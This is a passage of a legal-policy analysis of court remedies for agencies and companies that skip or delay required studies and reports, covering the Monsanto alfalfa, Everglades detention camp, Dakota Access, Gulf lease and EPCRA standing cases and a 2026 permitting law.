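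The majority also found the nationwide planting ban unnecessary, because Judge Breyer had already cancelled the approval that farmers needed to plant the crop legally. Justice John Paul Stevens, the only dissenter, doubted that the judge had forbidden a partial approval. He also pointed out that APHIS had little ability to monitor or enforce limits on planting (reprinted in WIMS, *Supreme Court Decides Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms*, 2010).

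Both sides claimed to have won. Legal Planet's *U.S. Supreme Court Issues Decision in Monsanto case* (2010) explained that Monsanto had won the appeal but still could not introduce the crop until the government complied with NEPA. Andrew Kimbrell of the Center for Food Safety, one of the plaintiffs, called the ruling "a significant victory", according to Biofortified's *Supreme Court decides on alfalfa case* (2010). In practice, the crop remained blocked for another seven months.

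### What the finished study changed

APHIS published the final impact statement in December 2010. The statement considered both full approval and approval with minimum distances and regional limits on where farmers could grow the crop. On 27 January 2011 the agriculture secretary, Tom Vilsack, chose full approval, as APHIS had in 2005. The missing study had therefore delayed the approval without changing its terms. Conventional growers gained almost four years in which nobody could plant new fields of the modified crop, and USDA promised research on how the gene spreads.

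Critics sued again, and in 2013 the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the new approval. The court held that APHIS had no power to restrict the crop once it had found that the crop was not a plant pest. Disclosure can change a decision only if the decision-makers are free to act on what they learn, and under this ruling even an alarming impact statement could not have led APHIS to limit planting to protect organic growers.

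APHIS was at fault for skipping the study, but Monsanto and Forage Genetics bore the cost of the delay, losing almost four years of sales. The agency paid no fine and only had to do the work it should have done in 2005. A company in the companies' position has good reason to press the agency for a full study before approval, even if the agency would accept a short one.

### The tests for an injunction

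A plaintiff who has won a case and wants a permanent injunction must show four things:

1. It has suffered an irreparable injury or will suffer one.
2. Legal remedies such as money damages cannot adequately compensate for that injury.
3. The hardship to each side, taken together, favours an order.
4. An order would not harm the public interest.

*Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008, Justia) sets out the Supreme Court's test for a preliminary injunction, which a plaintiff seeks before the case is decided. The plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships is in its favour, and that the order is in the public interest. A judge deciding whether to suspend an AI model over a late safety report would probably consider much the same factors.

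*Winter* concerned Navy sonar exercises off southern California. Environmental groups said the exercises would injure whales and other marine mammals, and that the Navy should have prepared an impact statement first. According to the syllabus of the US Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*, the Navy replied that it had trained there for 40 years without a documented sonar injury to a marine mammal. The appeals court had accepted a possibility of irreparable harm, but the Supreme Court required that harm be likely. It added that the Navy's interest in realistic training would outweigh the harm even if the groups were right about the harm and the law.

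In the alfalfa case, irreparable injury was the plaintiffs' strongest point, at least for seed growers. Farmers usually cut hay before it sets seed, so a hay field spreads few genes, but a contaminated seed crop passes the gene on to every field grown from it. In 2011 and 2012, USDA researchers examined alfalfa growing wild in seed-producing areas of California, Idaho and Washington. They found the gene at about a quarter of the sites where such plants grew. Some of it probably came from fields planted before the ban, and it can't practically be removed from roadside plants across three states.

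Money could cover part of the loss, since an organic grower can calculate the price premium lost on a contaminated harvest. But the grower would have to work out which neighbour's pollen contaminated the crop, and the general statute for challenging federal agencies does not allow damages against the government. Money also would not restore a seed line that a family had bred over decades.

The comparison of hardships was closer. A farmer who couldn't buy the modified seed could still plant ordinary alfalfa and would lose only the savings on weed control. But a nationwide ban also applied to farmers hundreds of miles from any conventional seed field, where it gave the plaintiffs almost no benefit. A ban limited to the main seed-growing areas would have been much easier to defend.

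There were also public interests on both sides. USDA expected the crop to reduce farmers' costs and produce more valuable hay with fewer weeds. Buyers of organic milk and exporters of hay had an interest in an alfalfa supply without the gene.

A preliminary injunction in early 2006 might have achieved more than the later ban. The plaintiffs could probably have shown that they were likely to win on the law, since they later did. Courts in California accepted a possibility of harm until *Winter* required likely harm two years later. If the plaintiffs had obtained an order before that spring's planting, farmers would never have planted the modified crop on a large part of the 220,000 acres.

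### Is a missing study enough?

Before 2010, federal courts in the western states generally presumed that a NEPA violation called for an injunction, except in unusual circumstances. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption in the alfalfa case. Alito wrote that a judge must find that the four-part test justifies an injunction, and that finding no good reason to refuse one is not enough.

The Court treats an injunction as an exceptional remedy because it can do far more harm than the violation itself. A project may be harmless even if the agency skipped a required study, and NEPA does not bar an agency from approving a harmful one. The alfalfa case supports this view, because farmers went without the crop for almost four years before APHIS approved it in 2011 with no restrictions.

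Critics of the ruling argue that the harm happens earlier, when officials decide without information, and that no later study repairs it. Stephen Breyer made a version of this argument as an appeals judge in *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), a case about a port in Maine. He reasoned that once an agency has committed to a project, changing course becomes steadily harder, because builders have signed contracts and officials have a decision to defend. In *Winter*, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected in dissent that an impact statement due after the exercises were over would defeat the purpose of having one.

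This argument fits the alfalfa case fairly well. When Vilsack made his decision in 2011, thousands of farmers already owned the crop, and the gene had spread beyond their fields. In 2005, regulators could have weighed the risk of contamination before any had occurred. But the argument doesn't prove as much as its supporters want, because a judge can accept that late studies are worth less and still ask whether a particular order would prevent enough harm to justify the burden it would impose.

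The critics' stronger point is that a plaintiff has to show that harm is likely, but the missing study is often the document that would have shown it. In *Winter*, the Court acknowledged that without an impact statement there may be little information about the harm, but it still left the burden of proof on the plaintiff.

### The Everglades detention camp

On 23 June 2025 Florida took over a small airport in the Big Cypress National Preserve, in the Everglades, to build a camp for immigration detainees that officials called Alligator Alcatraz. Neither the state nor the federal government had prepared an environmental study. Two environmental groups sued on 27 June and asked for an immediate order to halt construction, but by mid-July the camp was in use and held as many as 900 people. The first judge withdrew on 16 July without having issued the order.

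His replacement, Judge Kathleen Williams, began hearing evidence on 6 August. The next day she asked the government's lawyers to promise that nobody would build during a five-day break in the hearing. They declined, and she ordered a temporary halt to construction.

She issued a preliminary injunction on 21 August. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order* (2025) found that the camp was probably a federal project and that NEPA therefore applied. Contractors had laid 800,000 square feet of new paving, which threatened to send polluted water into the surrounding wetlands and towards the homes of the Miccosukee Tribe. The lights made about 2,000 acres less usable for endangered Florida panthers. She accepted that the government had a strong interest in detaining migrants, but said it had offered little evidence that it needed to do so in the Everglades. One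 state official testified that he had not looked at any other site.

Because construction was so fast, the government could also make two arguments against an order. It criticised the plaintiffs' experts for having no measurements from before construction, although nobody could have collected them in eight days and officials had since refused most requests to visit. It also argued that the harm was "too late to prevent". Williams rejected this because the defendants had contracted to buy 1.8 million square feet of asphalt, about a million more than they had laid.

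Her order barred further expansion and new detainees. It also gave the government 60 days to remove the lighting, the generators and some of the fencing, but let the tents stay.

Two weeks later, on 4 September, a divided appeals court suspended the injunction and paused the lawsuit during the appeal. Governor Ron DeSantis declared the camp "open for business" (Axios, *Alligator Alcatraz can stay open, appeals judges say, rebuking lower court*, 2025). The October deadline for removing the equipment passed with no order in force.

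In the latest ruling, on 21 April 2026, the appeals court cancelled the injunction by two votes to one. In *Friends of the Everglades, Inc. v. Secretary*, Chief Judge William Pryor (2026) concluded that NEPA probably did not apply, because Florida had built the camp on state land with state money and federal officials could not have overruled its decisions about construction. There was also no final federal decision for a court to review. The majority therefore did not consider whether the environmental harm was irreparable. Judge Nancy Abudu dissented, arguing that the federal government had asked for the camp and controlled detention there.

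Pryor's separate reason for cancelling the ban on new detainees was that immigration law forbids lower courts to restrain certain detention powers, except in individual cases. He suggested that this bar would not have applied to an order against federal construction of a camp not yet in operation, because any effect on immigration enforcement would have been indirect. An order that might have been lawful a few weeks earlier was therefore no longer available once detainees had arrived. Even an earlier order would not have saved the plaintiffs' case, though, because in the majority's view NEPA did not apply to Florida's construction.

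The camp closed in June 2026, before the appeals court's ruling formally took effect on 8 July. By August workers had taken away the generators and dismantled the tents, according to *'Alligator Alcatraz' is closed, but environmental lawsuit continues* (Bowman, 2026). Some of the removal Williams had ordered therefore happened months later, without a court order requiring it. The plaintiffs say that fencing remains and that the paving covers at least 20 acres.

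The plaintiffs filed an amended complaint on 12 August, adding claims under the Endangered Species Act. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Amended Lawsuit Filed Challenging “Alligator Alcatraz”* (2026), Florida applied for federal funding no later than 4 July 2025. In September, the appeals court had called it undisputed that no such application existed. If the plaintiffs are right, the judges suspended the injunction on a false premise. The new evidence may help show that the federal government had made a final decision to fund the camp. It helps less against the April ruling on control, because the majority required both federal funding and federal control before a state project counts as federal.

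### How much an order can still stop

The Florida plaintiffs acted far sooner than the alfalfa growers, and their order achieved much less:

| | Alfalfa | Everglades camp |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Approval in June 2005 | Takeover of the site on 23 June 2025 |
| Lawsuit | About 8 months later | 4 days later |
| First order to stop | 21 months after the start | 45 days after the start |
| Already done by then | About 220,000 acres planted | 800,000 square feet paved and the camp in use |
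| How long the activity stopped | 46 months for new planting | 4 weeks for new construction |

The difference comes partly from the appeals and partly from how fast each project grew. Farmers replant an alfalfa field only every few years, so after almost two years the modified crop had reached about 1% of the land, and a ban could still prevent nearly all future planting. In Florida, the state had finished the first phase of the camp before any judge held a hearing, so an order could affect only the camp's expansion and daily operation.

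Sugar beet farmers replant every year, and they adopted Roundup Ready seed much faster than alfalfa farmers did. Modified plants made up about 95% of the American sugar beet crop by August 2010, when a judge cancelled their approval because APHIS had again skipped the impact statement. He let farmers harvest what was in the ground. In February 2011, USDA allowed planting to resume under conditions because there was not enough conventional seed to replace the modified kind. It finished the impact statement more than a year later. The main argument for keeping the modified beets became that farmers and sugar factories depended on them.

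## The Dakota Access Pipeline and approvals cancelled after construction

The Dakota Access Pipeline has carried oil under a reservoir in North Dakota since 2017. In 2020 a federal judge cancelled its right to cross government land there because the Army had never prepared a full environmental impact statement. The judge also ordered the company to shut the line down. An appeals court upheld the cancellation but not the shutdown, so the pipeline kept operating. In December 2026 a new law barred courts from cancelling an approval because of a flawed NEPA study.

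### From a short study to a shutdown order

The pipeline runs about 1,170 miles from the oil fields of North Dakota to Illinois and cost $3.8 billion. Nearly all of it crosses private land, where it needed no general federal permit. The United States owns the land at Lake Oahe, a reservoir on the Missouri River, and the Army Corps of Engineers manages it. The developer, Dakota Access, needed an easement (a right to use a strip of someone else's land) to drill under the lake. The crossing is about half a mile upstream of the reservation of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, which takes its water from the lake.

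In July 2016 the Corps published an environmental assessment, the same kind of short study that APHIS had written for alfalfa, and concluded that the crossing would have no significant effect. The Tribe sued within days. Construction went on elsewhere, and by the end of the year the crossing was the main gap in the line. In December the Army declined to grant the easement, and in January 2017 it announced that it would prepare a full impact statement. Four days after taking office, President Trump told the Army to speed up its review. The Corps dropped the impact statement and granted the easement on 8 February, and the pipeline went into service on 1 June.

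Thirteen days later Judge James Boasberg ruled that the assessment was inadequate. The Corps had not properly considered how a spill would affect the Tribe's fishing and hunting, whether the risk fell unfairly on the Tribe, or how far experts disputed the Corps's conclusions. He sent the assessment back to be fixed but left the easement in force. In December 2017 he also required Dakota Access to finish a spill response plan for the lake, pay for an independent audit, and report to the court every two months on repairs and incidents.

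The Corps reaffirmed its conclusion in 2018. In March 2020 Boasberg found that it had still not answered serious criticism about the leak detection system, the operator's safety record, the difficulty of winter cleanup and the worst-case spill estimate. He ordered a full impact statement. On 6 July he cancelled the easement and gave the company until 5 August to shut down and empty the pipeline.

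The federal appeals court in Washington suspended the shutdown order on the day of the deadline. It reversed the order in January 2021 because an order to stop the oil was an injunction, and Boasberg had not applied the four-part test that the Supreme Court required in the alfalfa case. But it agreed that the Corps owed a full study, and it upheld the cancellation of the easement.

The Corps had estimated in 2020 that the study would take about 13 months. It published a draft in September 2023 and the final statement in December 2025, 69 months after Boasberg's order. By then the pipeline had been running for eight and a half years. In the final statement, the Corps recommended granting the easement again, with extra conditions such as better leak detection and more water monitoring, and left the formal decision for 2026.

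### How a pipeline runs without an easement

When Boasberg cancelled the easement, the company lost a property right, but the pipe stayed in place. It legally became an encroachment, an object on land without the owner's consent. The United States owns the land, and the Corps acts for it. The Corps could ask the Justice Department to sue for removal, set temporary terms, or do nothing. The appeals court left that choice to the Corps, which told Boasberg in April 2021 that it then had no plans to stop the oil.

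The tribes then asked Boasberg for an injunction. He refused in May 2021 because they had not shown that irreparable harm was likely before the Corps finished its study. A large spill would cause great damage but is unlikely in any given year. In October 2024 Standing Rock sued the Corps for letting the pipeline operate without an easement. Boasberg dismissed that case in March 2025, in effect telling the Tribe to wait for the study.

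Cancelling the alfalfa approval had worked much better because farmers needed it for every new field. A finished pipeline can keep operating without anything further from the Corps. Once the easement was cancelled, only the Corps, which had broken the law, clearly had the power to act.

### The test for cancelling an approval

Vacatur is the usual remedy when an agency breaks the general statute on agency decisions, but judges can choose remand without vacatur instead. Courts in Washington apply a two-part test from a 1993 nuclear case, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Healthy Gulf v. Burgum*, a 2026 ruling on oil leases, sets out:

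1. How serious is the error, and how much doubt does it leave about whether the agency chose correctly?
2. How disruptive would it be to cancel an approval that the agency may later restore?

Under the first part, an error is not serious if there is at least "a serious possibility" that the agency can justify its decision after reconsidering it.

In 2017 Boasberg left the easement in place mainly because he thought the Corps could probably fill the gaps in its assessment. He gave less weight to the company's costs, reasoning that anyone building in a heavily litigated field accepts some risk of disruption.

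By 2020 the dispute had shifted to which decision the Corps had to be able to justify. The appeals court asked whether the Corps could justify granting the easement without a full study, which it had already had one chance to do and failed. If the test were whether the Corps could justify granting the easement after a full study, the error would be minor, because the Corps would very likely grant it again. The court's reading of NEPA seems better, because otherwise an agency could skip the impact statement whenever it was confident of the result.

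Dakota Access estimated that the disruption from a shutdown could cost it $643 million in the rest of 2020 and $1.4 billion in 2021. Oil producers and the state of North Dakota would also have lost money, and some of the oil would have moved by rail, where accidents also happen. Judge Boasberg accepted that the losses would be large but not that they outweighed the violation. The appeals court had an easier decision because it separated cancelling the easement from shutting down the pipeline, and the cancellation alone disrupted very little.

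A pipeline can also keep running after a cancellation if regulators reissue the approval in time. In August 2017 the same appeals court cancelled the approval of Sabal Trail, a gas pipeline to Florida that had opened a few weeks earlier, because regulators had not properly considered the emissions from burning its gas. The regulators wrote the missing analysis and reissued the approval in March 2018, before the cancellation took effect, so gas kept flowing throughout.

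### Why it pays to build quickly

Courts assess the disruption from cancelling an approval as of the date they rule, so each mile of pipe laid and contract signed by then strengthens the case for leaving the approval in force. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) openly advises clients that reaching milestones such as the start of construction can strengthen the arguments against vacatur.

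A developer would often have reason to hurry even without this advantage. Suppose a project costs $1 billion and earns $200 million a year, and opponents bring a lawsuit over the environmental study that takes two years. Leaving aside interest and construction time, a developer that builds at once earns $400 million that it would have given up by waiting for the ruling. If the court then cancels the approval until the agency repairs the study, the developer has to stop, but it would also have been idle during the repair if it had waited.

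The fast developer does worse only if the agency finally refuses the project and the $1 billion is wasted. If r is the chance of that, building first pays when

$400 million > r × $1 billion

so waiting makes sense only if the chance of a final refusal is above 40%. Agencies seldom change their minds by that much. APHIS approved the alfalfa again without restrictions, and the Corps recommended the same crossing with some extra monitoring. The second part of the test then improves the odds further, because a developer that has finished building may not have to stop at all.

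A court could remove part of this reward for building quickly by ignoring what the developer spent after opponents sued. That would be fair to a company that knew the risk. But many of the people who depend on a finished project had no say in how fast it was built, and their losses are just as real. A preliminary injunction before construction starts is a more reliable solution, but the Supreme Court has made such injunctions hard to get.

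### What the Supreme Court changed in 2025

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote basin in Utah. Federal regulators had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court cancelled the approval, partly because they had not fully studied the effects of the extra drilling and refining. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects and that judges must defer substantially to the agency's choices.

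The Court also said that even if an impact statement falls short, judges need not cancel the approval "absent reason to believe that the agency might disapprove the project" after a fuller study. This comment wasn't necessary to the result, since the Court found nothing wrong with the impact statement in that case, but lower courts have followed it.

This is close to the question the appeals court declined to ask about Dakota Access. If the test is whether more study might change the agency's mind, the agency will nearly always win, because it has already approved the project once and usually still wants it. Plaintiffs can still argue that the comment covers only statements with gaps, and not cases like Dakota Access, where the agency approved the project without writing an impact statement at all.

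WilmerHale reviewed dozens of decisions from the year after the ruling and found that agencies won more than 80% of them. When an agency lost, courts tended to leave the approval in force if the error was limited and cancellation would have had severe consequences. However, one court cancelled a Forest Service study because its maps and plans were too vague for the public to comment on.

The agencies' 80% success rate is about the same as before the ruling. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting, examined 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022 and found that agencies won about 80%. The comparison is imperfect because WilmerHale included trial courts and because opponents may have stopped bringing weaker cases after the ruling. Still, the change in remedies may matter more than any change in how often agencies win.

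### A study written after the sale

In the oil lease case, Congress had ordered the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management to hold a lease sale in the Gulf of Mexico by 31 March 2023. Environmental groups sued before the sale, and the bureau offered about 73 million acres two days before the deadline.

In 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the bureau's impact statement had two serious gaps. It estimated greenhouse gas emissions from outdated data, and it ignored a report that the endangered Rice's whale lives in a wider area of the Gulf than scientists had thought. He concluded that the sale "may well have been different" in scope if the bureau had done a proper study.

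While the parties were arguing about the remedy, the bureau finished another impact statement, and in February 2026 it relied on that statement to reaffirm the sale without changes. The groups asked Mehta to stop surveys and drilling on the leases until the bureau had done a proper study, but they did not ask him to undo the sale, which Congress had required.

On 21 May 2026 he refused, and sent the decision back to the bureau while leaving it in force (remand without vacatur). He found that the error was not serious enough to cancel the decision, because the new statement showed that the bureau would very likely reach the same result. He did not decide whether the new study was sound, because he needed to find only that the bureau could probably justify its decision.

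The lessees' spending settled the second part of the test. They had paid almost $250 million for the leases. Chevron alone had paid nearly $13 million in rent and said it had invested $110 million in data and $25 million in contractors' work. The groups objected that the companies had bid knowing about the lawsuit. Mehta agreed that this put the losses in context but still counted them, citing the Supreme Court's concern in *Seven County* about delay and cost.

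His decision still leaves the whales some protection. Any drilling plan needs a further environmental review, and the leases require companies to follow updated measures to protect the species. Because a lease sale is an early step, far more checks follow it than remain for a pipeline that is already carrying oil. But the case is awkward for anyone who wants agencies to study effects before they act, because the bureau lost over a flawed study, wrote a new one that supported what it had already done, and relied on it to keep the sale intact.

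### The permitting law of December 2026

Congress has now made this outcome compulsory. The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November 2026. The House followed on 1 December by 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favour (Williams, *House Passes Permitting Bill With Support From 46 Democrats*, 2026). President Trump signed it two days later (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026).

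Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) describes the main changes to lawsuits, and a summary by ENR and EPW Democrats, the Democratic members of the two Senate committees behind the bill, covers the choice of court:

| | Before | Under the new law |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue | Six years | 150 days |
| Who can sue | Anyone the decision harms | Only those who also commented on the study |
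| Where a case starts | Usually a district court | A federal appeals court |
| Remedy for a flawed study | The court can cancel the approval or leave it in force | The court can only send the study back, and the approval stays in force |

The comment requirement doesn't apply to projects whose comment period ended before the law took effect.

The bill as introduced also barred preliminary injunctions for NEPA violations, according to *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (Bookbinder, 2026), a memo by a lawyer who opposed the bill. He thought the 150-day limit would cause few problems because opponents usually sue as fast as they can, but the alfalfa growers took about eight months to sue and would have missed it.

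Under these rules, Boasberg could have ordered an impact statement for Dakota Access, but the easement would have stayed valid. Oil would have flowed with or without them, but the Tribe would have lost its argument that the pipeline has no right to be there, which is one of its few forms of pressure on the Corps.

Another part of the law, called "project certainty", limits an agency's power to change or withdraw a permit after granting it. Bookbinder expects this to stop an agency from acting on a corrected study's findings. The law firm Arnold & Porter reads the provision more narrowly in a memo sent to Congress by C2ES Action (2026), a climate group that supported the bill. The firm points to exemptions for court orders and for action under any applicable law or regulation. If Bookbinder is right, a court can order a better study, but nobody can use it to change the project. The courts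 will have to settle this question, which matters more than the filing deadline.

Congress had less restrictive options. A 2024 Senate bill by Joe Manchin and John Barrasso would also have given opponents 150 days to sue and made agencies act within 180 days when a court sent a decision back, but it would have left courts the power to cancel approvals. The SPEED Act was closer to the new law. The House passed it 221 to 196 in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Permitting Revamp Passes House, Faces Fresh Test in Senate* (2025). Newsday reported that it would have limited who could sue and which remedies courts could order.

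### Delay against compliance

Supporters of the new law wanted to stop lawsuits from killing projects that already have approval, as ClearPath Action's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026) puts it. In the Breakthrough Institute's sample, the court case over a study ended an average of 4.2 years after the study was published. Agencies won about four in five of these cases, so most of that time went on approvals that the courts upheld.

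That average exaggerates the time projects lose. It covers only cases that reached an appeals court, which are the slowest, and many developers keep building while a case is pending. But lenders may withhold funding until the case ends, and agencies write longer studies because they expect to defend them in court. Newsday cites a finding that environmental reviews often run to nearly 600 pages and take nearly five years.

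For some projects the cost is very large. The developers of the Mountain Valley Pipeline, which carries gas through West Virginia and Virginia, expected to spend about $3.5 billion and finish in 2018. Courts cancelled several of its permits during construction. The pipeline opened in 2024 at a cost of nearly $8 billion, after Congress had approved it by statute. Not all of the increase came from lawsuits, and many of them relied on laws other than NEPA.

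Opponents of the new law argue that agencies now have no reason to do the studies properly. Sankar (2026), in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, warns that NEPA will be almost impossible to enforce, especially against officials who act in bad faith. Bookbinder (2026), in *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, imagines a two-page impact statement that finds no significant effects from a coal plant in the middle of a poor neighbourhood. In that case, a court could at most order the agency to expand the statement.

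The penalty F in the deterrence condition from the first section has dropped to almost nothing. Suppose agencies lose 20% of cases and courts used to cancel the approval in half of those. A developer whose opponents sued would have had a 10% chance of losing its approval, at least for a time, which was a good reason to press the agency for a thorough study. Now that chance is zero, and the agency risks only some extra work.

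Bookbinder concedes in a footnote that the change is smaller than it looks, because judges had already become reluctant to cancel approvals. When they do, the agency usually reaches the same decision again, after a delay that burdens everyone. This is true of typical cases, but the remedy was most useful in the unusual case where an agency ignores NEPA altogether and knows that a court might cancel the project's approval as a result.

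Arnold & Porter's memo offers a better answer. Judges can mostly still grant the same relief as before under the other laws that govern permits, so agencies will need good environmental analysis to defend their decisions under those laws. This should hold for a project that fills wetlands, for example, because the Clean Water Act has its own requirements. The answer doesn't help where NEPA is the only law that covers the harm, as it was for the alfalfa growers.

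The new law does penalize officials when a study is late. Under the original bill, according to Bookbinder, senior career officials involved in a late review would have to spend at least half their working week fixing the failure, and the head of the agency could not travel more than 25 miles on official business until the study and the remaining permits were issued. He doubts that these rules are constitutional. The Senate kept the travel ban and, according to the Democrats' summary, clarified that it covers the head of the Army Corps of Engineers, whose study of Dakota Access took 69 months.

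## Late chemical reports and the right to sue

Opponents of a pipeline can usually get a court to examine the missing study, even if the remedy is weak. People who sue over a late chemical report may not get a court to consider their claim at all. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), the Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of a case against a Chicago company that had ignored its reporting duties for seven years. The company had filed all the missing reports shortly before the plaintiffs sued, and the Court held that a judge could therefore no longer remedy their injury.

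### Two yearly reports and a daily penalty

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 (EPCRA). By 1 March each year, companies that keep hazardous chemicals must send an inventory to a local planning committee, a state commission and the fire department. By 1 July, users of large amounts of certain toxic chemicals must tell the EPA and the state how much they released in the previous year.

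The deadlines matter most in an emergency, because a fire crew has to guess what is in the building if the inventory has not yet arrived. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondent* describes how emergency crews relied on this information after an explosion at a fertilizer plant and during the Midwestern floods of 1993.

The inventory is cheap to prepare because companies already collect most of the information for other purposes. The Seventh Circuit's *Citizens for a Better Environment v. Steel Co* (1996) cites an estimated cost of less than $500 a year. The maximum penalty at the time was $25,000 per violation, and each day and each recipient who was not sent the inventory counted as a separate violation. A company that sent it to none of the three required recipients could owe $75,000 after one day. In practice, the EPA kept the full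 amount for the worst cases. Its penalties started as low as $200, and it charged less for later days.

*EPCRA Section 326* (EPA, 2022) reproduces the provision that lets "any person" sue a company that fails to file. The person must first give 60 days' notice to the company, the EPA and the state, and can't sue if the EPA is already pursuing the violation. The court can impose penalties, which go to the US Treasury, and order the company to comply. It can also make the losing side pay the winner's litigation costs.

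### Why none of the requested relief was enough

Citizens for a Better Environment, an environmental group, sent its notice to the Steel Company on 16 March 1995. The company filed its overdue forms on 1 May, 46 days later. The EPA took no action, and the group sued on 7 August.

A trial judge dismissed the case because the company was no longer in violation. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, revived it. The act allows suits over forms required "under" it, and the court read this to cover the act's deadlines, so a late form was still a violation. The court also reasoned that nobody would spend money looking for violators if a company could end any case by filling out a form.

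The Supreme Court did not decide which reading was right. It asked instead whether the group had standing. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, assumed that the missing information had injured the group, but found that nothing it had asked for would repair the injury:

| Relief requested | Why it would not repair the injury |
|---|---|
| A declaration that the company broke the law | The company did not dispute that it had failed to file |
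| Civil penalties | The money would go to the Treasury, not the group |
| The costs of investigating and suing | The act covers only litigation costs, and a plaintiff can't gain standing by suing for the cost of the suit |
| Permission to inspect the company's records, and copies of its reports | These would help prevent future violations, but the group had not alleged that any were likely |

Sheldon (1998), in *Steel Company v. Citizens for a Better Environment*, quotes Scalia's remark that seeing a wrongdoer punished gives a plaintiff only "psychic satisfaction". Scalia's reasoning leaves very little room for suits over late reports, because a court order can't undo the delay once a report has arrived. Damages could compensate someone for the delay, but EPCRA doesn't provide for them.

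### Do penalties repair anything?

All nine justices agreed that the case should end. Justice John Paul Stevens would have dismissed it because he read EPCRA as not allowing private suits over violations a company has already corrected. But he disagreed with Scalia about penalties, arguing that punishing and deterring a wrongdoer helps the person injured. He pointed out that private citizens in England and the American colonies used to prosecute crimes without receiving any money. He also objected that, under Scalia's reasoning, the group would have had standing if Congress had given it part of the penalty, but had none because the whole amount went to the Treasury.

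The federal government supported the group, arguing that because new reports come due every year, a penalty for past lateness makes the next report more likely to be on time. The government's lawyers also thought a company that complies only when threatened with a lawsuit may well stop complying later.

In another article on the case, *Steel Company v. Citizens for a Better Environment*, Roblan and Sage argue that late information causes an injury that continues after the reports are filed. Emergency planners who receive seven years of reports at once still have to update their plans, and residents remain at greater risk until the plans are updated.

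Scalia's best argument for the majority was that deciding which violators to punish is the executive branch's job, and that Congress can't hand it to people with no more at stake than the general public. But members of this group lived near the plant. The company's seven years of missed filings also seem a better guide to whether it would file on time the next year than the one set of forms it filed under threat of a lawsuit. The group weakened its case by not alleging that the company was likely to miss another deadline.

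Hecker (1998), in *EPCRA Citizen Suits After Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment*, doubts that such an allegation would often succeed, because a company can promise to comply. He notes that companies can usually prepare the forms within a few weeks. They can therefore wait for a notice, file within the 60 days and avoid a private suit, much as sponsors of clinical trials can use their cure period.

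Sheldon counts eight reported citizen suits under EPCRA before the ruling, and in every one the company supplied the information as soon as it received the notice. The threat of a suit thus reliably produced missing reports, at least in cases that reached court. But only the penalty gave companies a reason to file before anyone complained, and the ruling lets them avoid that penalty in a private suit.

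A suit can survive if the company denies that it owes a report at all. Within weeks of the Supreme Court's decision, a federal judge in Arizona let a group sue a metal products company that claimed to store too little of the chemicals to be covered. A declaration that the duty applied would have settled a real dispute.

### Laidlaw and violations that continue

Two years later the Court was more willing to let private plaintiffs sue for penalties. Laidlaw ran a hazardous waste incinerator in South Carolina and repeatedly discharged more mercury into a river than its permit allowed. When Friends of the Earth gave notice in April 1992 that it would sue, Laidlaw asked the state to sue it instead. Laidlaw and the state settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period. The trial judge let Friends of the Earth sue anyway, and Laidlaw broke its mercury limit 13 more times before the judgment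 in 1997.

The judge refused an injunction because Laidlaw was by then largely complying, but imposed a penalty of $405,800. An appeals court threw the case out, relying on *Steel Co.* The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Friends of the Earth, Inc. v. Laidlaw Environmental Services (TOC), Inc.* (2000). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that if a violation is continuing when the plaintiff sues, a penalty can help the plaintiff by stopping it and discouraging another. A defendant that starts complying after being sued can end the case only by making it "absolutely clear" that the violation won't recur. Scalia dissented, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas.

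Law professor Michael Healy sees the decision as a move away from Scalia's narrow approach in *Steel Co.* But the Court did not overrule *Steel Co.*, so the date of the lawsuit is decisive. A company can escape a private suit by filing its report on day 59 after a notice, but can still face a penalty if it files the day after the group sues. This matters more to polluters, who may need months to install new equipment, than to companies that only have to complete a form.

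The penalty was also low. It equaled only 37% of the $1,092,581 that the trial judge found Laidlaw had gained by breaking the mercury limit. The judge thought Laidlaw's legal costs would make up the difference.

### When missing information is an injury

In *Steel Co.*, the Court assumed without deciding that a lack of information can be an injury. It decided the issue three months later in *FEC v. Akins* (1998). A group of voters wanted the Federal Election Commission to treat the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a lobbying group, as a political committee, which would have required it to disclose its donors and spending. The Court let the voters sue, holding that being unable to get information that the law makes public can be a concrete injury, even if millions of other voters lack it too.

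The two rulings are consistent because the voters still did not have the information, and a court could help them get it. A plaintiff can therefore sue over a missing disclosure but may lose standing if the disclosure arrives before the suit.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) made it harder to sue over information. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It also told them about the possible match separately from their credit files, although the law required a single complete disclosure. The Court held 5–4 that people can sue for damages only if they suffered a concrete harm, even if Congress has given them a right to sue.

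According to Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021), the separate mailing did not qualify because the plaintiffs had received the information, though in the wrong format, and had not shown that the format caused them any further trouble. The Court distinguished *Akins* partly because that case involved a law entitling the whole public to the information.

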